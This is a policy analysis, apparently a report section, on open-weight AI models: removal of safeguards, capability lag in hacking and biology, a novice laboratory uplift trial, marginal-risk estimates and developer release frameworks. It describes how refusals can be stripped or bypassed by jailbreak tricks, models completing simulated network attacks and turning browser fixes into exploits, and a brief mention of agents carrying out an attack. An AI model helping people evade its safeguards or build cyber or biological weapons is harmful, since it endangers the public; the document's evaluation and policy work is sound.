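Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to make models tamper-resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse. Several of the open problems they list concern filtering. Developers need filters that work across many languages and on images as well as text, and they may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of an expensive training run. Nobody can yet predict when a model will develop a hazardous ability from harmless documents that a filter correctly let through. There is also still no tamper-resistant defence for cases where the user supplies the documents.

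Few developers say much about using the existing methods. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and some of those passages concerned later training instead of pretraining. None of the documentation mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may do more than they report, but Casper and colleagues see little commercial incentive for this work, since a company bears the cost of a safeguard that mainly benefits the public.

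Sharing the work could reduce that cost. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models but withheld the text that the filter had removed. A statement of research aims, produced in Singapore in 2026 by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends shared filters for weapons-related content because they are easy to share and no developer gains from training on such content. The claim that no developer gains is right about explicit weapons material, but it may be too optimistic about dual-use biology, which developers of scientific models want in their training data.

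The same statement describes careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, but not as a replacement for the control a developer gives up by releasing the weights. It calls for research on better unlearning and on worst-case testing before release. It also asks governments and companies to prepare for misuse that these measures fail to prevent, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing software flaws faster.

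## How capable the open-weight releases of 2024 to 2026 are

Premise 4 is that open-weight models are capable enough for the removal of their safeguards to matter. Part of that claim is about how well the models perform on tests. The test evidence is now fairly good for hacking, but far fewer tests have been published for biology.

### The main releases

Developers do not consistently publish weapons-related tests when they release a model's weights. Meta reported tests on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons when it released Llama 3.1 in 2024, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's launch paper for R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, included no such evaluation.

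Z.ai reported no results on cyber ability or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and released the weights after testing with vetted security partners.

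CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), government bodies from two countries, tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Meta's Muse Glimmer followed in August, Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Weapons-related evaluation at release |
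|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) | July 23, 2024 | Yes, on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 20, 2025 | None in the launch paper |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | August 5, 2025 | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 6, 2025 | Unclear; CAISI published cyber scores in December |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | April 2026 | Unclear |
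| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | June 16, 2026 | No cyber or safeguard results from Z.ai; CAISI published its own in July |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 27, 2026 | Cyber only, by UK AISI and CAISI; unclear for Moonshot |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta (US) | August 2026 | Unclear |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Late August 2026 | Yes, on hacking |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Promised by November 4, 2026 | Moonshot's own hacking test |
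| Hy4 flash | Tencent (China) | November 2026 | Tencent's own cyber tests of Hy4, a related model |

Since gpt-oss, the documented tests of new open-weight models at release have mostly concerned hacking, so there is little evidence of how well the newest ones handle dangerous biology.

### How far open models trail closed ones

To measure capability lag, researchers usually take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the months between the two releases.

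Early in the period, open-weight models could lag well behind closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the largest version of Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skill, more than a year after GPT-4's release. But DeepSeek R1 appeared only four months after o1-preview, the OpenAI model that introduced a new style of step-by-step reasoning.

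Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in score is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, so there is no sign in these estimates that the general gap is still closing.

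Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would take. With that lag, the leading closed model can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the leading open one can. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but its estimate puts open models slightly further behind than Epoch's does.

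Both figures may still be too low, because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks and the questions can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a gap measured at four months could be seven or eight. The paper also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

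CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit the suspicion about public benchmarks. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 4.8 was then among the strongest closed models on public sale. On a well-known public programming test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 fairly close to Opus 4.8, at 75 percent against 87. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older.

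The most detailed measurement of open models' hacking ability is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, the hardest of which would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. It also had them attack simulated networks from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimates that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

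Other estimates for hacking fall in the same range. Lyptus Research found that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The study also estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model should manage tasks about half as long as the closed leader can. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the lag.

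UK AISI warns explicitly against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for biology. The other measurements support that warning, because they disagree on how hacking compares with general ability. Epoch finds that open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than they do overall. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, whose hacking matched a closed model from February 2026 while its overall ability matched one from December 2025.

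A lag of only months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, and UK AISI says the GLM-5.2 result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump. If open models catch up in the usual 4 to 7 months, defenders have that long to prepare for freely available models that are much more dangerous.

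Someone without a powerful server has to wait longer for frontier performance. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. For a person working alone at home, this lag is more relevant than that of the largest open models.

### Hacking ability from Kimi K3 onwards

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The most serious result is full code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The Last Ones tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

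The leading American models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The other figures come from the joint assessment.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | Not given | 0 | 20 |
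| Step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly the weaker model at hacking, though it scored modestly higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. CAISI's report two weeks earlier had given GLM-5.2 21.4 percent, so a difference of two or three points probably means little. The agencies also call their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

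Kimi K3 completed the entire attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts. The most capable closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and provides initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model would probably do worse against a company that monitors its network. But an attacker can try many companies, and attempts are cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

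The comparison with American models also overstates the gap that a malicious user would face. The agencies switched off the American models' service-side safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public cannot get those versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the network, so it may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model that keeps refusing.

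How well the tests measure the model's general ability is open to dispute. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 trailed only the two strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, suspects in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned the model towards the standard benchmarks and left it more brittle elsewhere. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the model's poor ExploitBench result is consistent with his suspicion.

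Other open models soon overtook these results. Epoch has ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, which draws on about fifteen cyber benchmarks. At its August launch, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models, at about the level they had reached in January or February, before their April jump. Epoch researchers reported in late October that, despite this lag, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases of the browser, which millions of people use, at roughly $1,000 per release.

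GLM-5.3 also has about one-ninth as many parameters as Kimi K3, so it is far easier to host. The difficulty of hosting the largest open models therefore gives less protection against misuse than it seems to.

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by filtering. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5 percent. The restricted model still beat its predecessor, The Indian Express reported, and nobody outside the company had verified the figures. If the figures are accurate, the filtering slowed the growth in open-weight hacking ability but did not stop it.

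### GLM-5.2 in biology

SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risk, ran the test mentioned earlier in which GLM-5.2 refused no hacking or dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web, SaferAI also found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI could not complete its cyber benchmark on it. The Next Web gives no biology scores, so the only available measure of the biology lag is the rough estimate of "a few months".

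CAISI's results on refusals were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Well-known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same kind of skill but state no bad intent. This fits Tech Against Terrorism's finding that models refuse less when a request states a research purpose.

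GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in CAISI's test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. The results therefore show how readily GLM-5.2 answers such questions, and add nothing to SaferAI's finding about its knowledge of biology.

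CAISI also left the model's built-in refusals in place throughout, and says its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### Dating a level of biological capability

Without good biology scores, one can still estimate when open models reached the general ability at which closed developers became worried. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out that their newest models would give meaningful help towards a biological weapon. They had not shown that the models would do so, but both companies added stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic first did this on May 22, with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and applied the same safeguards to GPT-5 on August 7.

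With a four-month lag, which is Epoch's average, open-weight models would have matched Claude Opus 4 on September 22, 2025, ChatGPT agent on November 17 and GPT-5 on December 7. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. At eight months, the dates move to January 22, March 17 and April 7, 2026.

Epoch's scores allow a check on two of these estimates. Claude Opus 4 scored 143 on the index. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, released on July 25, 2025, scored 146, so an open model had reached Opus 4's level within about two months. GPT-5 scored 150, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026. Kimi K2.6 reached 152 on April 20, more than eight months after GPT-5. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so these dates could easily shift. But the lag clearly varies a lot around the average, with one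 match arriving two months early and the other more than four months late.

Estimates of the lag vary partly because researchers count it differently. Kimi K2.6 scored about level with closed models from November 2025, so counting back from the open model gives a lag of five months. Counting forward from GPT-5's release until an open model matched it gives more than eight months, because open models come out at intervals and none that good came out sooner. The forward count is the right one for deciding how long a closed developer's safeguards delay misuse, and it can be much longer or shorter than the published averages.

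The gap between open and closed models also varies by subject. CAISI gave several models the same graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 79 percent correctly, and the version of DeepSeek R1 released six days later answered 81 percent, so open models had no measurable lag behind Opus 4 on these questions. Kimi K2 Thinking reached 84 percent in November 2025, close to GPT-5's 87 percent. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91 percent, so the test is no longer useful for comparing the best models. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, however, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51 percent, compared with 67 percent for Opus 4.

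In UK AISI's tests, frontier models first beat biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions in early 2024. Laboratory work demands more than answering questions, and late that year the models began to write feasible experimental protocols. If the general lag of four to eight months applied to biology, open models would have passed the first milestone by about September 2024 and the second by about August 2025. Nobody has shown that it does, and writing a protocol depends on skills that a general index may not reflect.

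These dates show when open models reached a level of general capability, not necessarily when they became dangerous. The threshold for danger is uncertain because both companies acted on risks they could not rule out. They also seem to have set it at different levels. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147 on Epoch's index, a little above Claude Opus 4, yet OpenAI placed it below the level that called for stronger biological safeguards. Either the companies judged similar abilities differently or the index misses what matters for biological weapons, so an open model with a matching score may not have the abilities that worried Anthropic.

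An open model could also match the general score with much less hazardous knowledge if its developer had filtered the training data well, and one with a lower general score could be stronger in biology. Only a direct test, ideally on a copy without refusals, could measure a model's hazardous knowledge. Trials with people would still be needed to measure how much that knowledge helps someone in a laboratory.

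By this estimate, anyone could download a model by April 2026 with about the same general ability as GPT-5, which OpenAI had considered risky enough to need extra protection eight months earlier. If that precaution was justified, the protection lasted roughly eight months against people willing to use an open model instead. The open release may have added little danger, however, if OpenAI was being too cautious.

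## What an unguarded model adds to a weapons attempt

Open-weight models have reached the general ability that worried closed developers in 2025, but an attack doesn't become more likely just because a model scores well. The other half of premise 4 concerns marginal risk, which is how much a release changes the probability of harm, multiplied by the severity of that harm. Someone planning an attack already has search engines, textbooks, older open-weight models and closed models that sometimes fail to refuse. A new model adds no marginal risk by giving an answer that was just as easy to get from one of these.

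### Small probabilities and many attempts

Suppose a biological attack has an information stage, in which the attacker works out what to do, and later stages such as getting materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the agent. In this invented example, an attacker without the new model has a 0.3 chance of getting through the information stage and a 0.01 chance of getting through all the later stages. The chance of success is 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.003. If the model raises the chance of getting through the information stage to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the chance of success doubles to 0.006.

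After this doubling, 994 attempts in 1,000 fail instead of 997. But if 100 people make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 26 percent to about 45 percent. And if a successful attack would kill a million people, the release adds 3,000 expected deaths per attempt.

The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the uplift, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Most people with the skill to carry out an attack evidently have no wish to. According to the American security think tank CNAS (2024), lone actors, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted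 biological attacks, with limited success because the weapons are so hard to build and use. A model that supplied some of the skill they lack would matter most to them. It might also lead more people to attempt an attack by making one look feasible, which the example leaves out.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares the release of an open-weight model that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons with a world in which only well-guarded closed models have that ability. Greenblatt estimated that the release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points and kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. With his figure of 30 million deaths from COVID-19, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would come to 30,000 deaths a year, so much of the total must come from the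 increase beyond 0.1 points and from the possibility of worse pandemics. A reader, Vasco Grilo, calculated that 100,000 deaths would add about 4 percent to the average yearly toll of epidemics.

Greenblatt calls his estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. It also assumes that the model gives amateurs significant help, and researchers have since tested that assumption in a laboratory.

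### What happened when novices used models in a laboratory

In late 2024, a US national commission on biotechnology concluded that models did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons beyond that posed by existing sources of information, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), Bengio and colleagues saw growing evidence that models were lowering some barriers for both novices and experts, but noted that governments and companies keep key evidence confidential.

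The best public evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and set them five tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The models ran without input and output filters, which removes one reason they might have failed to help.

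The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2 percent), and so did five without (6.6 percent).

The models seem to have helped more with parts of the work. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. On the task of growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could instead have made success less likely.

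The main result is only weak evidence that models make no difference, because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rate they saw without models, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the invented example.

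The participants' experience helps explain the modest results. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices may not know enough to notice the errors. People who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them lightly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what careful laboratory work looks like.

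The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The laboratory stocked the materials, participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, and the researchers simplified some of the work. Success would not have shown that someone could set up a laboratory and do all the work alone.

The trial also provides little evidence about models released in 2026. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and received GPT-5 with about two weeks left. Open-weight models had probably matched these in general ability by April 2026. If their ability in biology kept pace, the trial is a fair guide to what a novice could have got from an open-weight model at that time. It is a poor guide to anything stronger, because newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back and can do more of the work themselves. In *Can LLM Agents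 Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents (models that can operate software) and found that they could take the first steps in using specialised biological tools. The researchers think this could reduce the expertise people need for such tools, but recommend separate tests of whether agents can design anything with them.

No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. RAND's Steph Guerra said in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. That is an informed opinion, but outsiders cannot check it.

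A trial of novices also cannot measure what trained people gain. A biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model may be much more useful to a biologist than to an undergraduate. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by someone who works on AI and bioengineering, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways. It also argues that these tools cannot invent a wholly new virus, and that nobody can make one without access to the biology supply chain.

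### Whether skill and materials are the real barrier

Many biologists find the trial's main result unsurprising because they regard tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words, as the real barrier. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They think models can describe in words what a person needs to know to complete a difficult technical project.

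Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They cite the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also cite conversations in which three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1, gave guidance the pair judged accurate on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

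Someone with accurate guidance would still have much to do before producing a virus. Hong and colleagues' participants had newer models and a stocked laboratory, and nearly all failed a comparable series of tasks. Brent and McKelvey also knew enough to recognise good answers. But Hong and colleagues' trial may understate what a determined person could do, since participants worked four hours a day and were not allowed to study the tasks at home, while an attacker could spend years on the project. The Norwegian case supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that a determined person can master hard technical work alone. It also weakens the case for a large marginal risk, because the man did the work before language models were available.

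Even someone with the necessary skill needs materials. Guerra describes getting information from a model as "one small step" in a long process that also includes obtaining materials, building and testing the agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the biology test used in the Deep Ignorance experiment, gives three replies to the objection that materials and equipment are the true bottleneck. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may make them easier to get. Some knowledge helps people get around the controls on materials. And knowing about more dangerous agents can make an attack more severe even if the attack is no easier to carry out.

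The reply about controls matters most for the arithmetic because the invented example assumed that a model improves only the information stage. A model that helps someone evade controls would also raise the chance of getting through the later stages. In an October podcast for RAND (2026), Guerra treated help with evasion as a separate kind of risk, alongside uplift and the design of weapons not found in nature. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials, so they did not test this kind of help.

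### Which attackers refusals would stop

A lone novice lacks knowledge, equipment and colleagues. If a model refuses to provide the knowledge, a novice with no other way to get it may give up. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reports that RAND's researchers think people with few resources might fail for lack of either information or materials.

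An organised group can recruit a trained member and buy equipment but may still lack a specialist. A model could fill some of that gap by explaining why an experiment failed. Such groups may gain more than novices do, because they know enough to use the answers but still need them. Public evidence on this is poor, since the main trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Refusals in an open-weight model would give little protection against such a group, because one competent programmer could remove them.

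A state programme has its own specialists and can train its own models. RAND's researchers suggest that controls on access may not affect such programmes at all, and that governments have to deter states by making them expect worse consequences if they attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears above all that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models for its own military and police, and he considers it irrelevant whether those models have open weights.

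How much an unguarded model adds depends as much on the field as on the attacker. In biology, most attempts fail at the hands-on stages, but a successful one could do enormous harm because a pathogen reproduces and spreads. RAND's strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19.

Chemical weapons also require materials and laboratory work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a 2022 experiment in which a model proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within six hours, some of them potentially deadlier than known chemical weapons. These were only designs, and an attacker would still have to make one in quantity. Chemicals do not reproduce, so the amount an attacker can produce and deliver limits the harm. The same increase in an attack's chance of success therefore adds less risk than it would in biology. There seems to be no public laboratory trial of uplift in chemistry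 like the one Hong and colleagues ran.

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and a model can carry out many of the steps itself, as Kimi K3 did in the simulated company network. Forkast noted before the release that anyone who downloaded the weights would get the same help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of completing the information stage from 0.3 to 0.6 and the later stages from 0.01 to 0.05. The chance of success then rises tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.03, instead of doubling. Attackers can also repeat attempts against many targets with little effort. Most cyberattacks do far less harm than a pandemic would, but a release is likely to lead to more cyberattacks sooner than it would contribute to a pandemic.

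The table gives a rough judgement of how much a refusal would hinder each attacker if nobody removed it.

| Attacker | Biological | Chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Moderately, though most attempts would fail anyway | Moderately, for the same reason | A lot, because the model can do work the novice cannot |
| Organised group | Somewhat, if it lacks a specialist | Somewhat, if it lacks a specialist | Moderately, by reducing speed and scale |
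| State programme | Very little | Very little | Very little |

Refusals therefore matter most against a novice attempting a cyberattack. They could matter as much in biology if models get better at turning a novice's efforts into working results. In both cases, the protection depends on the novice not finding one of the many models already published with their refusals removed.

### The case for openness

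Defenders can use the same models, so a release may lower the probability of harm as well as raise it. Technology companies made this argument in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter published on Microsoft's website on July 24, 2026. Three days later it had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. A later version lists more than 270, including OpenAI, which had not signed at first.

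The companies concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more flaws come to light when many teams can examine a system. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone depends on a few of them, each failure affects more people.

Hugging Face had provided an example that same month, when closed models blocked its analysis of the attack by OpenAI's agents and it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that Hugging Face had used the model to contain the attack "very quickly". The Argentine site Formosa Deportiva republished the CNBC report as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

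GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, so the case shows a real benefit but not that the benefit outweighs the harm. A closed developer could offer verified defenders a less restricted version, but that helps a company only if it has been verified before it is attacked.

Amodei replied to the letter on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using them would not stop misuse because the people he was worried about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He agreed with the companies about cost, competition and customers' control over their own systems. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He worried that a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing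 a defence would take years even in the best case.

Anthropic sells closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from open ones, so both sides have money at stake. They are also partly discussing different fields. The companies' examples of defence come from cybersecurity, and their letter does not mention biological weapons. A defender who finds a software flaw with an open model can sometimes fix it the same day, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. However, Amodei's concern is about sufficiently capable models, and the trial of mid-2025 models gives little evidence that novices had a model that capable.

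Greenblatt defends openness for a different reason. He thinks open weights help independent researchers study how to keep powerful AI under human control, and that this benefit probably outweighs even the 100,000 expected deaths a year. He still declines to campaign for such releases because the expected death toll is large and the benefit is uncertain. Someone who thinks humans are unlikely to lose control of AI would have little reason to accept that tradeoff.

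### Safeguards that do not depend on the model

In the invented example, the model doubled the chance of success by improving the information stage. If better controls on materials then cut the chance of getting through the later stages from 0.01 to 0.002, the overall chance of success with the unguarded model would fall to 0.0012, less than half of what it was before the model's release.

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and two aim to detect misuse by monitoring how people use models and sharing warning signs. Publishing a model's weights undermines much of this. The other four measures work regardless of which model the attacker used. One widens screening of the products and customers involved in making biological weapons, and the other three aim to deter attacks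 through early warning, identifying who was responsible, and responding quickly to an outbreak.

Gene-synthesis screening is the most developed of these. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer looks suspicious. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* explains that screening is appealing because an order reveals both what someone wants and who they are. Someone who runs a model privately doesn't have to reveal either. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening could remove most of the risk from a model that helps amateurs, though not from a later model that speeds up research on new weapons.

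Screening has weaknesses that AI may make worse. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening, which looks for resemblance to known threats. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes existing screening as uneven and recommends a standard system that uses AI. An attacker might also split purchases among several suppliers so that no single order looks suspicious. RAND's researchers want companies and governments to pool their records, which could reveal the pattern.

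In the United States, screening of DNA orders is still mostly voluntary. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the Trump administration dropped the previous government's framework in 2025 and promised a stronger one, which had not appeared by September 2026. Bills in both houses of Congress would address the gap. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity specialists in calling for mandatory screening. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* quotes an open letter that proposes extending the requirement to the equipment for making DNA. Someone who owns a machine doesn't have to order from a company that screens.

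An American law would not cover every supplier. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and ChinaTalk points out that a customer could send an order to whichever country has the loosest screening. RAND found that several of its nine measures become less effective if the United States acts alone.

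## What developers can still decide before release

A developer loses most of its control over a model once it publishes the weights, but it chooses whether to publish them. Before release, it can test what the model could do without its refusals, delay the release, share the weights with a few outsiders first, or keep them private permanently. A defender of the developer route can therefore accept that refusals are easy to remove and still reject the first conclusion, because outsiders cannot remove safeguards from a model they do not have.

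The argument relies here on premise 5, that some developer will always release an open-weight model. Whether that premise is true depends on what companies have promised, what they have done, and how many of them would have to hold back.

The choice matters because it is final. Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, was getting more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. They favour staged release, which lets a developer change its plans before the weights are public.

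Z.ai followed this pattern when it held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai opened it more widely through its own service before releasing the weights. The delay gave defenders some warning, but the public still got a model that could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

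### What the companies' frameworks require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, when a model reaches the "High" level in biology, chemistry or hacking, OpenAI must apply security controls and add safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership on whether to go ahead.

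Both requirements are hard to reconcile with publishing weights. Security controls exist largely to stop people from taking the weights, and most safeguards against misuse do not carry over to a downloaded model. An OpenAI model at the High level would presumably have to stay closed unless the company made an exception.

Meta publishes some of its most capable models, so its rules matter more in practice. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and applies the same standards whether a model is open, available through a controlled service or closed. How strict those standards are depends largely on which safeguards Meta counts. If it counts refusals that anyone can remove from an open-weight model, the same standard allows more risk for the open model than for the closed one.

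Meta's record on disclosure is also mixed. *Beyond the Binary* points out that Meta released the Llama 4 weights without publishing an assessment against its own framework, which at the time did not commit it to disclose anything. The newer framework introduces published safety reports, which should at least let outsiders see what Meta tested.

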